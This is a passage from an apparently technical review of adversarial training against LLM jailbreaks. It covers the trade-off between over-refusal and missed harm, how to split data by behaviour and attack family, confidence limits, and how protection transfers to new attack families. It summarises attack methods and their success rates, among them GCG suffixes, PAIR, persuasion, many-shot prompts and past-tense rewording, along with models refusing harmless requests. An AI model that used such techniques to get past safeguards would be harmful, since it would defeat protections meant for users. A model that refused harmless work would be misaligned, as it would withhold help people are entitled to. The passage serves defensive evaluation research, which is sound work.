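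$$\text{over-refusal}(t) = P(s(x) > t \mid \text{harmless}), \qquad \text{missed harm}(t) = P(s(x) \le t \mid \text{harmful})$$

Lowering the threshold $t$ reduces missed harm but increases over-refusal. Plotting the two rates for every $t$ gives a trade-off curve. Changing $t$ only moves the model along its curve, whereas better recognition of harm lowers the whole curve.

A fine-tuned model has no threshold to adjust, so a developer has to trace the curve by testing several versions. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) trained three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo in which attacks made up 11%, 15% and 16% of the data. A larger share made the model harder to jailbreak but increased refusals of harmless requests. A developer can also vary the learning rate, test checkpoints from different points in training or scale the finished adapter up and down, as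 *MIXAT* did. The developer then chooses an acceptable over-refusal rate and compares each defence's ASR at that rate, using the same prompts and judge for all.

Another approach is to fix the level of safety and compare over-refusal. Wang and colleagues did this for classifiers that screen a model's responses, setting each threshold just strict enough to block every successful jailbreak and then measuring how many ordinary requests the classifier would block. Against PAIR, the figure was about 6% for two versions of Llama Guard 2 and under 0.4% for three classifiers from HarmBench. But requiring zero successful attacks makes the result depend on the single worst case. Wang and colleagues' own classifier had no adjustable threshold and missed one of 321 stored attacks, so its over-refusal figure was 100%. Allowing a small attack success rate would give a steadier comparison.

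A single score that combines safety and helpfulness can hide the trade-off between them. Irpan and colleagues chose their final models by the harmonic mean of the two. A model that is 90% safe and 60% helpful scores 0.72, and so does one that is 72% safe and 72% helpful, although a developer might strongly prefer one of them. The chosen Gemini 2.5 Flash model answered 73.1% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, but some of their other training runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash gave weaker protection with less over-refusal, so that figure reflects only one of the possible trade-offs.

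The unmixed models have lower ASRs than the mixed ones, so neither kind is better on both measures, although Gupta and colleagues describe the mixed models as strictly better trade-offs. A fairer test is to compare the mixed models with what a developer could achieve without mixing. A crude option is to send each request at random to either the original model or the one trained only on attacks. The ASR and refusal rate would then fall between those of the two models, in proportion to the share of requests sent to each. For example, sending 43% of requests to the tuned 8B model would give the same 49.0% refusal rate on WildJailbreak as the mixed model, and an ASR of 7.4%. The table gives the results of this calculation for the hardest-half models.

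| Model and test | Jailbreak-like harmless refused | ASR, mixed training | ASR, random choice between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, WildJailbreak | 49.0% | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| 8B, WildGuardMix | 51.2% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| 3B, WildJailbreak | 66.2% | 3.4% | 7.1% |
| 3B, WildGuardMix | 72.5% | 1.8% | 1.9% |

Mixing beats the random choice on WildJailbreak, so it improved the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones there. On WildGuardMix it does no better, and on the 8B model it looks worse, though the gap of about one point may be noise. Stopping the attack-only training early might be a stronger baseline than the random choice. Gupta and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 prompts, which would allow that comparison, but they report results for only one checkpoint per run.

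### Is the cost inherent?

Comparisons between models once suggested a strong link between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing the harmless prompts in their hard subset. Successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo fit the same pattern. They refused fewer of the harmless prompts, down from 57% to 13%, but the last version refused only 62% of the harmful ones. Adding a system prompt that told models to be both helpful and safe made all four models tested refuse more prompts of both kinds.

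Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found almost no relationship across 21 open models. The correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance was −0.03. Four of the models show how widely they varied on OR-Bench:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
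| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Cui and colleagues correlated two refusal rates, so a general tendency to refuse would raise both. Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe content, which a model can avoid producing without refusing. Qwen's figures show that a model can do well on both measures, at least when nobody disguises the requests. But a comparison between models can't show what happens when a developer makes one model safer. Stronger models may do better on both measures than weaker ones, which would hide a trade-off within each model.

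Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, offer an explanation for why training causes over-refusal even when every label is correct. For a harmless request $x$ with a helpful answer $y$ and a possible refusal $y'$, they define the model's preference for refusing as

$$m = \log p_\theta(y' \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

A training step of size $\eta$ on harmful requests changes this by approximately

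$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,(g' - g)\cdot \bar{g}$$

where $\bar{g}$ is the loss gradient from the harmful requests, and $g'$ and $g$ are the gradients that would teach the model to refuse $x$ or to answer it. In Llama 2 7B, $\bar{g}$ was more similar to $g'$ than to $g$ for harmless requests that look harmful. Learning to refuse harmful requests therefore tended to make refusal of these requests more likely too. The gradients from different harmful requests also resembled one another, so their effects added up, while those from harmless requests were more varied.

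Training can counteract this pressure. Chen and colleagues' method, GOAL, takes the gradient of each look-alike request (a harmless request that resembles a harmful one) and removes the part that lies along the main directions of the harmful requests' gradients. It also trains the model to represent the two kinds of request differently. They tuned low-rank adapters on 500 examples, including 100 harmless look-alikes. Llama 2 7B originally answered 26% of held-out prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 500 examples raised this to 66%, and GOAL raised it to 77%. The safety score on JailbreakBench stayed at 96% throughout, and accuracy on four general ability tests fell by less than one percentage point.

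Most of Llama's improvement therefore came from the data, and a smaller part from the method. On Gemma 7B, however, ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered the share of these prompts answered from 62% to 58%, while GOAL raised it to 70%. The safety tests seem to consist mainly of plain harmful requests, so the results may not carry over to training against jailbreaks.

WildJailbreak gives more direct evidence about jailbreaks. Adding harmless prompts to Llama 2 7B's harmful training prompts reduced refusals of jailbreak-like harmless prompts from 54% to 1.6%, while ASR rose only from 0.2% to 1.7%. This is far better than the result Gupta and colleagues got from mixing, but the training set was much larger, with 50,000 prompts of each of the four types, and the model had not already been trained to refuse. The test prompts also used the same pool of tactics as the training prompts, so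 the model may refuse other harmless prompts more often.

Training without harmless data may give some protection without making a model refuse more harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 2 27B to match its internal activations on plain and disguised versions of the same request. The attack success rate fell from 71.3% to 13.5% on ClearHarm and from 44.4% to 24.6% on WildGuardTest, while the share of harmless prompts the model answered rose slightly on both over-refusal tests. Training on response text lowered the attack success rate further, but the model answered slightly fewer harmless prompts. The differences in over-refusal are well within the margin of error for these small tests.

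Recent commercial models still sometimes show the trade-off. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cyber-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but refused more harmless ones too. Neither comparison isolates the effect of adversarial training, since many things change between models.

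Some refusals of harmless requests are unavoidable, because people with different intentions can send the same prompt. A shopkeeper and a thief might both ask which shoplifting methods are most common, and no training data can teach a model to tell their identical prompts apart. In most harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, however, the underlying request is itself harmless, so the prompt contains the information the model needs. Better data or training methods should therefore prevent much of the over-refusal that Gupta and colleagues measured.

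## How should the data be divided so that test attacks are unseen?

A low attack success rate (ASR) is evidence that a model resists new attacks only if the test attacks were absent from training. The usual way to split a dataset is to shuffle its rows and set some aside for testing, which works when the rows are independent. Attacked prompts aren't independent, because each behaviour appears under several attacks and each attack is applied to many behaviours.

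### Why a random split fails

Suppose a developer applies one attack from each of 8 families to 200 behaviours, which gives 1,600 prompts. A random 80/20 split puts 1,280 of them in the training set and 320 in the test set. One of the test prompts might be a request for a program that records keystrokes, written in a cipher. The same request appears in seven other prompts, under the seven other attacks, and each of these has about a 20% chance of landing in the test set too. The request is new to the model only if all seven do, and the probability of that is about

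$$0.2^7 \approx 0.00001$$

On average, between five and six of the seven are in the training set. Only about one random split in 2,000 would keep at least one behaviour completely out of training.

The cipher isn't new either, since about 160 of the 200 prompts that use it are in the training set. The test therefore measures whether the model refuses a new combination of a familiar request and a familiar attack style. A model could pass by memorising the 200 behaviours or the eight styles. Collecting more behaviours wouldn't help, because the probability that a test behaviour also appears in training depends on how many prompts share each behaviour.

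### Holding out whole behaviours and whole families

The solution is to choose entire behaviours and entire families to hold out, preferably before generating any prompts. If the developer holds out 40 behaviours and 2 families, the grid divides like this:

| | 6 training families | 2 held-out families |
|---|---|---|
| **160 training behaviours** | 960 prompts for training | 320 prompts that test new families |
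| **40 held-out behaviours** | 240 prompts that test new behaviours | 80 prompts that test both |

The 240 new-behaviour prompts test whether the model refuses new requests in the six attack styles used in training, but a model that had only learned to spot those styles would also do well on them. The 320 new-family prompts test whether it refuses training requests presented in new styles, but a model that had only memorised topics would do well on those. Neither shortcut works on the 80 doubly new prompts, so they are the best evidence of how the model will handle an unfamiliar attack on an unfamiliar request.

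The developer also needs a baseline for behaviours and attack families that appeared in training. The 960 training prompts can't provide it, because the model was trained to refuse those exact texts and the result would partly measure memorisation. The developer has to generate new prompts for the same behaviours and families, for instance by starting the suffix search from a different string or using another persuasion strategy. A fixed template always produces the same text for the same request, so the developer must write a new version of the template or keep some of the 960 prompts out of training.

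Three invented models show how to read the results:

| Model | Familiar (fresh prompts) | New behaviours | New families | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 4% | 45% | 48% |
| B | 3% | 40% | 6% | 47% |
| C | 3% | 5% | 8% | 10% |

Model A has learned to recognise the disguises, model B has learned to recognise the topics, and model C has learned something more general. A random split would not distinguish them, because all three would have an attack success rate (ASR) of about 3%. Each test also needs harmless prompts to catch over-refusal.

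Some behaviours and attacks are harder to resist than others, so the developer should also run the original model on every test set. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) randomly divided HarmBench's 200 standard behaviours into 100 for training and 100 for testing, then ran the same attacks on both halves. They trained only on plain requests, so all the attacks were new and the halves differed only in their behaviours. A comparison model, Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned only on harmless conversations, complied with 55% of GCG prompts for the training behaviours but 73% for the test behaviours. A developer who didn't compare each defended model's figure with the undefended model's figure on the same prompts could mistake part of this 18-point gap for a failure to generalise.

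Behaviours held out at random usually come from the same categories of harm as the training behaviours, which makes the test easier. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, introduced a defence that disrupts a model's internal representations of harmful output. They trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm and tested every model on all six. Protection depended largely on how close the test category was to the training category. A developer who worries about new kinds of misuse should therefore also hold out a whole category, such as cybercrime, for testing.

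### When do two attacks belong to one family?

How well a split keeps test attacks unseen depends on how attack families are defined, and researchers define them differently. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors that look for signs of a jailbreak inside a model, and reported results for twelve families. Two of the twelve search for suffixes, two use an attacker model to refine a prompt, and three are persuasive rewordings that differ in which model wrote them. If families that the paper describes as working the same way are combined, the twelve become eight. Reporting them separately is useful, but a developer who trained on two of the persuasion sets and held out the third would mostly be testing on the same kind of attack written by a different model.

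In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) sorted 19 attacks into five groups. They grouped persuasive rewording with TAP's tree of rewrites, because a language model writes the prompts in both, and translation with disguises such as code completion. This grouping suits their aim of picking strong representatives of each group, but it might be too coarse in some places and too fine in others for a held-out test.

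A workable rule is to treat two attacks as one family if any of these is true:

- **They use the same mechanism.** One specific sentence, without the name of either method, describes how both get past a refusal. "Searches for a string of tokens that makes compliance likely" covers GCG and its variants.
- **They share material**, such as templates, a list of strategies or the instructions to an attacker model.
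- **A simple classifier confuses them.** The developer trains a classifier to distinguish prompts from attack A from harmless prompts. If it catches attack B about as often as it catches fresh prompts from A, the chat model could rely on the same cue.

The classifier's results can justify merging two families but not separating them, because attacks that look different may still work in the same way. Merging is safer in doubtful cases, since a mistaken merge only leaves fewer families to test, while wrongly separating two attacks makes the model seem more resistant to new ones than it is.

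An attack that combines two families belongs to both. For example, an encoded multi-turn conversation is a held-out attack only if training includes neither encoded nor multi-turn attacks. By this rule, most of the attacks that Peng and colleagues call out-of-distribution are new variants of known families.

### Overlap between behaviours

Two differently worded rows can request the same behaviour, in which case a split by row number leaks just as a random split does. AdvBench is the best-known case. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that several dozen of its entries amount to asking how to build a bomb. According to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced the dataset, a language model wrote the requests ten at a time from five examples drawn from a pool of 50, which probably explains much of the repetition.

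Mazeika and colleagues counted 58 distinct behaviours among AdvBench's 520 entries, an average of about nine versions of each. If every behaviour had exactly nine versions, then under a random 80/20 split, a test entry would have only about a three-in-a-million chance of having no near-copy in the training set.

A file of attacked prompts can contain even less variety. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the released prompts for one suffix attack all shared the same request and differed mainly in the suffix. They rebuilt the set with 850 requests, 520 from AdvBench and 330 from another collection. The new set is much more varied, but it still has AdvBench's repetition, so by Mazeika and colleagues' count it contains at most 388 distinct behaviours.

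To check for near-duplicates, a developer can use a text-embedding model to score the similarity of every pair of behaviours, then read the closest pairs. If one complete answer would satisfy both requests, they belong in the same group, and the whole group goes on one side of the split. The similarity score alone isn't enough, because requests to kill a Python process and to kill a person have similar wording but need different answers.

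Using a different benchmark for the test doesn't guarantee new behaviours, because benchmarks borrow from one another. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, assembled 100 harmful behaviours for testing attacks and defences. They took 18 from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench or an earlier competition whose data HarmBench absorbed, and wrote the other 55 themselves. HarmBench's 200 standard behaviours are in turn modelled on AdvBench and the same competition. The known overlaps are:

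| Training behaviours from | Test behaviours from | Possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | JailbreakBench | 18 of 100 |
| HarmBench or the competition | JailbreakBench | Up to 27 of 100 |
| AdvBench | HarmBench, standard behaviours | Unknown, so the developer must compare meanings |

Hu and colleagues, for example, trained on HarmBench requests and tested on JailbreakBench. Some of the 27 borrowed behaviours may be absent from their training set, so 27 is an upper limit on the overlap. JailbreakBench records where each behaviour came from, so researchers can easily leave out the borrowed ones or report them separately.

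Separate figures still need to be compared with the original model's. On Vicuna with no added defence, Chao and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded on 81% of the behaviours from HarmBench but only 58% of the new ones. If leakage lowered the first figure to 58% after training and the second didn't change, the two would match, and anyone who looked only at the trained model would miss the leak.

Published models and prompts create further overlap. HarmBench officially assigns 40 of its 200 standard behaviours to a validation set and the other 160 to the test set. Zhang and colleagues trained on a random half of the behaviours, which would include about 80 from the official test set. Their own test is sound because it uses the other half, but the official HarmBench test wouldn't be a fair test of their models. Chao and colleagues release successful attack prompts and suggest using them for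 adversarial training. A developer who trains on these prompts can no longer test on them, and must also remove the behaviours they contain from the test set.

### Overlap between attacks

Test prompts can still request new behaviours in wording that was also used in training. SafeEdit uses different templates for training and testing, but 38 of its 48 templates rely on pretending, so at least 23 of the 33 outside the training set must too. It therefore tests generalisation to new templates much better than to new attack families.

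To find templates shared by the training and test sets, a developer can replace the behaviour in each prompt with a placeholder and search both sets for long runs of identical words. This search misses new templates built on old ideas, which only the rule for families can catch.

Language models reuse phrases, so test attacks can also resemble the training attacks if the same model wrote both. Mixtral wrote some of WildJailbreak's training prompts, and Chao and colleagues also used Mixtral as the attacker in PAIR. A model trained on WildJailbreak might therefore resist the PAIR prompts in JailbreakBench partly because it recognises Mixtral's style. Nobody seems to have measured the effect in this case. Evaluators can check for it by having another model write some of the test attacks, confirming that both sets work about equally well on the model before adversarial training, and then comparing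 their success rates on the trained model.

WildJailbreak is harder to split because each prompt can mix tactics from several families. To hold out persuasion, a developer would have to remove every training prompt that uses a persuasive tactic. If 5% of the tactics were persuasive and each prompt used four tactics, this would remove about 19% of the data. Without this filtering, calling persuasion unseen would be misleading.

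The original model's safety training may also have covered a held-out attack. One popular role-play template worked on 90% of JailbreakBench's behaviours with Vicuna but on none with Llama 2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably patched it because it was well known. If a developer held this template out and tested it on Llama 2, the ASR would probably be zero whatever the new training did. Developers rarely know what a model's earlier training included, so in practice "unseen" means absent from the training under test. Held-out families should at least succeed fairly often against the original model, because otherwise the test can't show whether the new training improved robustness.

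### Harmless prompts need a split too

Zou and colleagues' circuit breakers provide the clearest reported case of leakage in an over-refusal test. The method trains a low-rank adapter on two datasets, one of harmful content to disrupt and one of harmless content on which the model should stay the same. Zou and colleagues state that the harmless dataset included XSTest, an over-refusal test.

Hu and colleagues later compared several defences on XSTest. Their scoring gives lower figures than *MIXAT*'s. The original Llama 3 8B answered 66.0% of the harmless requests, the circuit-breaker model answered 67.2%, and four adversarially trained models answered only 44 to 46%. Hu and colleagues point out that the circuit-breaker score probably reflects training on the test, so the comparison isn't meaningful.

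Other results suggest that the method does increase unwanted refusals. Zou and colleagues also found that refusals on WildChat rose from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3 8B and from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral 7B. Zhang and colleagues trained their own circuit breakers with UltraChat conversations as the harmless data, and refusals on XSTest rose from 2.8% to 10.0% on Mistral 7B and from 4.0% to 5.2% on Llama 3.1 8B. Their models and training sets differ from the original ones, so the exact effect of including XSTest is unknown.

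Training on XSTest is a reasonable way to reduce over-refusal, as long as the developer then measures over-refusal on different prompts. Checking this means searching all the training data, including data used only to preserve general ability, for every harmless test prompt. Tehabsim and colleagues did this for their detectors, removing test prompts that were already in the detectors' reference data.

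Harmless prompts often come paired with harmful ones, as in JailbreakBench, which matches each harmful behaviour with a harmless request on the same topic. Both prompts in a pair should go on the same side of the split, since training on the harmless one would make the topic familiar to the model. The developer can also apply the held-out attacks to held-out harmless requests to check whether the model refuses prompts merely because their style is unfamiliar.

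### Choosing settings without looking at the test

A developer who never trains on the test attacks can still overfit to them by using them to pick a learning rate or a checkpoint. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true attack success rate of 10%, and the developer tests each on 80 prompts. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the ten measured rates will be about 5% on average by chance, and reporting it would halve the apparent risk. Neighbouring checkpoints tend to make similar errors, so the bias is usually smaller than this, but it always makes the model look safer.

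The developer can avoid this by using a validation family, an attack family kept out of the trial runs and used to choose settings. From the 960 training prompts, the developer might set aside one of the six families and 20 of the 160 behaviours. The trial runs would then train on 700 prompts, covering 5 families and 140 behaviours. The validation data would include 140 prompts that apply the new family to training behaviours, 100 that apply training families to new behaviours, and 20 in which both are new. Once the settings are final, the developer can train again on all 960 prompts and run the test once.

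Zou and colleagues chose their settings using stored attacks on HarmBench's validation behaviours, which protects against overfitting to the test behaviours. This would also protect against overfitting to the test attacks only if the stored attacks came from different families than the test attacks.

A related problem is that competing methods may be tuned unequally. Hu and colleagues addressed this by tuning all settings on the older method, continuous adversarial training, and using the same settings for their own. Any bias this introduced probably favoured the older method. A validation family is still necessary, because settings chosen on the test attacks would make both methods look better than they are.

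The judge used in the final test can leak into development in the same way, so Mazeika and colleagues supply a separate judge for development. To check for any of these problems, a reader can ask for a list of every decision the developer made after training began and the data used for each. If the developer used the test attacks to make any of those decisions, the attacks have become validation data.

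### Rotating the held-out family

There are 28 ways to choose two families from eight, and some pairs will make a model look much better than others. Choosing the pair at random, before training, prevents a developer from picking the one that gives the best result, though the draw can still be lucky or unlucky.

Leave-one-family-out testing reduces the role of luck by using each attack family as the test family once. In the running example, the developer would train eight models, each with six families for training, one for validation and one for the test. The same 40 behaviours are held out throughout. Each run has 960 training prompts, as before, and 40 test prompts in which both the attack family and the behaviour are new, giving 320 test prompts over the eight runs. Low-rank adapters make this affordable. *MIXAT* estimates that one run of its own method costs $11, so eight runs at that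 price would cost about $90, not counting the attacks.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) used this design for a detector of prompts that try to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. Each of the four runs excluded a different attack family from both training and validation. In every run, the detector caught at least 99.9% of the held-out attacks and flagged no harmless prompts. It may have learned a very general rule, or the four families may share some feature that makes them easy to distinguish from the harmless prompts. The rotation alone doesn't show which explanation is correct, so this is another reason to test whether a simple classifier confuses the families.

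The eight results measure the training method, not any one finished model. If the developer then trains a final model on all eight families, no held-out family remains to test that model, and the rotation gives only an estimate of how it would handle a ninth family. The eight runs also share most of their training data, so their results aren't independent.

Tehabsim and colleagues studied a detector in which a single random seed chose the reference data and the test prompts and also set up part of the detector. Results varied when they changed the seed, but they couldn't tell why, so they changed only the reference data and held everything else fixed. For a chat model, separate seeds for the split, the attacks and the training would likewise allow the effect of each to be tested separately.

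### How uncertain are the results?

If none of the 80 doubly new prompts succeeds, the true ASR could still be above zero. With a true rate of $p$, the probability of no successes in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The limit is about 3.7% for 80 prompts and about 7.2% for the 40 behaviours in *MIXAT*'s standard test, where several reported rates are exactly zero.

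Even the 3.7% limit may be too optimistic, because the 80 prompts contain only 40 behaviours, each under two attacks. A model that firmly refuses a request under one attack may be more likely to refuse it under the other. If the two results always agreed, the test would contain only 40 independent observations and the limit would be 7.2% again. Without any successful attacks, the data can't show how strong this link is, so the cautious choice is to set $n$ to the number of behaviours.

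When some attacks succeed, the developer can estimate the uncertainty in the ASR by *bootstrapping*, or repeatedly resampling the test data. Because the two prompts for each behaviour are linked, each resample should draw 40 behaviours at random, with repeats allowed, and keep both prompts for every behaviour drawn. The developer calculates the ASR for each resample and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Tehabsim and colleagues used 2,000 resamples. Bootstrapping can't estimate the uncertainty when no attacks succeed, because every resample gives an ASR of zero.

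Uncertainty about families is much larger. Suppose that both held-out families fail completely and that they are a random sample of all the families attackers might use. With $n = 2$, the formula gives an upper limit of 78% on the share of families that would work, so most of them still could. If all eight families failed in a rotation, the limit would fall to about 31%. The sample isn't random, however, since researchers tend to test attacks that are public, automated and cheap. Adding more prompts from the same two families would narrow the estimate only for those two.

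*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) shows how much can depend on the choice. The paper tested several safeguards on 100 behaviours, three times each, with a genetic search and with attacks driven by a language model. The table gives the results for two of the safeguards:

| Safeguard | ASR, genetic search | ASR, attacks driven by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | 3% | 19% |
| Prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |

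A developer would choose the guard after testing only the genetic search, but the prompt after testing only the language model. The attacks also broke different behaviours: against the guard, 55 attempts succeeded only with the language model and 6 only with the genetic search. The genetic search tried a median of 720 candidates per behaviour and the language model only 24, so part of the difference comes from effort. These safeguards aren't adversarially trained models, but relying on one or two attack families causes the same problem for both. Results should therefore appear separately for each family, along with the number of attempts the attacker made.

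### A short protocol

1. Group near-duplicate behaviours, along with their harmless counterparts. Group the attacks into families and write down the rule before training.
2. Run every family against the original model. Choose the test families at random from those that succeed reasonably often, and choose a separate validation family.
3. Hold out about a fifth of the behaviour groups, then generate the training and test attacks separately. Use different templates and, where possible, different writer models.
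4. Search for shared text, borrowed benchmark behaviours and harmless test prompts in all the training data.
5. Choose every setting on the validation family, with a different judge from the one for the final test. Then fix the settings and retrain.
6. Test the original and trained models on new behaviours, new families, both together and fresh familiar prompts. Give the attacker the same number of attempts each time, and include harmless prompts.
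7. Report the number of successes and attempts for each family, with uncertainty calculated by behaviour.
8. If the budget allows, repeat the process until every family has been held out once.

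## Does the training protect against attacks it did not include?

Training usually protects a model against new harmful requests that use a familiar jailbreak method, and against small changes to that method. The evidence on new attack families conflicts. Some models gain almost no protection against a family left out of training, while others, trained only on harmful requests without a jailbreak, resist nearly every attack tested.

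### Variants of a known attack

Peng and colleagues built RapidResponseBench to measure how well a developer can block an attack after seeing only a few examples of it. The benchmark has six attack strategies. The developer gets one or more successful prompts for each, and the test measures ASR on new prompts of the same kind and on an altered version:

| Strategy | Known form | New variant |
|---|---|---|
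| PAIR | A second model refines the request | Some words are also translated or misspelt |
| ReNeLLM | The request is part of a table or program to complete | It is part of a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | The prompt asks the model to relax its rules | It adds a second instruction that conflicts with refusal |
| Many-shot | The prompt has many examples of compliance | It has more examples |
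| Crescendo | A conversation approaches the topic gradually | The user's messages are also encoded |
| Cipher | The request is in one of two simple codes | It is in a different code |

The best defence fine-tuned a separate classifier to block jailbreaks and left the chat model unchanged. Peng and colleagues used Llama Guard 2 as the classifier and placed it in front of GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They started with one example per attack strategy and had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of it, aimed at other harmful requests. Averaged over the three chat models, the tuned classifier cut ASR by 99.6% on the known attacks and by 93.6% on the variants. These are relative falls, so an ASR of 50% would drop to 0.2% on known attacks and 3.2% on variants.

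The imitations account for much of this. The average ASR over known attacks and variants was 12% when the classifier trained only on the observed prompts, repeated to fill the dataset, and about 1.3% when it trained with all the imitations. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest to write the imitations lowered ASR by about 40%, though ASR did not fall steadily across the models in between.

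In another defence, a language model wrote regular expressions, which match surface patterns in text, to catch the observed prompts. Written from one example per strategy, these rules cut the attack success rate more than fifteenfold on the known attacks, but they lost much more of their effect on the variants than the tuned classifier did.

The test is easier than it sounds because, although the training and test sets use different AdvBench entries, many of those entries are near-copies of one another. The over-refusal measure is also lenient. The classifier was trained on harmless WildChat queries and then tested on more WildChat queries. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains why its refusals hardly rose. Few ordinary queries resemble a jailbreak, so a classifier that blocked every coded message, harmful or not, could still do well on this measure.

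A chat model also has a harder task than a classifier, because it must use the same weights to recognise harm and write the answer, while a classifier only labels the prompt. Peng and colleagues could also adjust their classifier's threshold to keep over-refusal steady. Their experiment shows that a few examples contain enough information to recognise close variants, but it does not show that fine-tuning a chat model would use that information as well.

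Even a very simple variant can defeat a fine-tuned chat model. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, fine-tuned a model to refuse prompts filled with examples of compliance. The attack then needed more examples, but it still worked once the prompt was long enough. With $n$ examples, the negative log-probability of the harmful response falls roughly as

$$C\,n^{-\alpha}$$

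and fine-tuning mainly raised $C$, leaving $\alpha$ about the same. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling $C$ would force the attacker to use four times as many examples. That is a real cost, but models with long context windows leave plenty of room for it.

Wang (2026), in *On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training*, measures how far test prompts are from training prompts. Wang trains low-rank adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on subsets of WildJailbreak, and uses each model's own vector representations of the text to select 47 prompts with many close neighbours in the dataset and 2,999 test prompts at varied distances. If refusal drops quickly with distance, the model has learned something narrow. If refusal stays high, the model has either learned a broader rule or started to refuse everything, so refusal of harmless prompts must also be measured across distances. Distance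 in this space also mixes topic with style, so two prompts that use the same jailbreak technique could be far apart because they ask for different things.

### New attack families

Rewording a harmful request in the past tense can be enough to get around refusal training. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) rewrote harmful requests from JailbreakBench as questions about the past. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the original requests, but when the attacker could try 20 past-tense versions of each, it complied at least once for 88% of the requests. Future-tense versions worked less well, perhaps because models treat questions about history as more innocent than questions about what someone might do next.

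Andriushchenko and Flammarion then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on data that included refusals of past-tense requests, and the model learned to refuse them. The gap was therefore easy to close once someone had found it, but the original refusal training had not closed it. The result also doesn't show that a model trained to refuse one grammatical form will refuse others.

*MIXAT* has the most useful comparison between families, because it tests models trained on different attacks against the same set of attacks. The table shows ASR for Zephyr 7B, and its last column shows the share of harmless XSTest requests the model answered. The test set has 40 behaviours, so one behaviour is 2.5 percentage points. The at-least-one ASR also counts plain requests.

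| Training | PAP | TAP | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-written templates | GCG | At least one | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 90.0% | 100% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Persuasive rewording only | 2.5% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 57.5% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| R2D2 (suffixes) | 65.0% | 15.0% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 45.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT (shifted embeddings) | 40.0% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
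| MIXAT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MIXAT with GCG | 0.0% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

The model trained on persuasive rewording blocked almost all of the persuasion attack, PAP, but GCG suffixes still worked on 22 of the 40 behaviours. GCG failed on every behaviour against R2D2, but persuasion worked on 26. For each model, at least one attack succeeded on 77.5% of behaviours (the at-least-one ASR), so an attacker who could try all the attacks would do equally well against either.

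Some of R2D2's resistance to PAIR and TAP probably comes from refusing most requests, even harmless ones, rather than from transfer. It answered only a third of XSTest's harmless requests and 30% of another set of 40 simple harmless questions. Mazeika and colleagues also found it much weaker against PAIR than it appears in this table. Its failure on persuasion is more striking because it refuses so much.

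The results for CAT suggest that training protects better against a new attack if it resembles the training attack in whether it keeps or replaces the request's wording. The attack CAT trains on keeps the original wording. GCG, AutoDAN and human-written templates also keep it, though they add text, whereas PAP, TAP and PAIR replace it. Across the four models in *MIXAT*'s tests, the attacks that add text succeeded against CAT on at most 12.5% of behaviours, while those that reword succeeded on 25% to 72.5%. Training on persuasive rewording transferred well to TAP and PAIR on Zephyr, which fits this pattern. The persuasion-trained model also resisted AutoDAN, which fits it less well.

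On the other models, training on persuasion alone was less effective:

| Model | PAP, before | PAP, after | GCG, before | GCG, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 87.5% | 2.5% | 85.0% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.0% | 2.5% | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 57.5% | 10.0% | 70.0% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 60.0% | 35.0% | 70.0% | 80.0% |

Only Zephyr gained any protection against GCG. The results for the other three models changed by one to four behaviours, which could easily be noise. On Qwen2.5 32B, AutoDAN's success rate rose from 17.5% to 55%, an increase of 15 behaviours, so training against one attack can apparently make a model more vulnerable to another.

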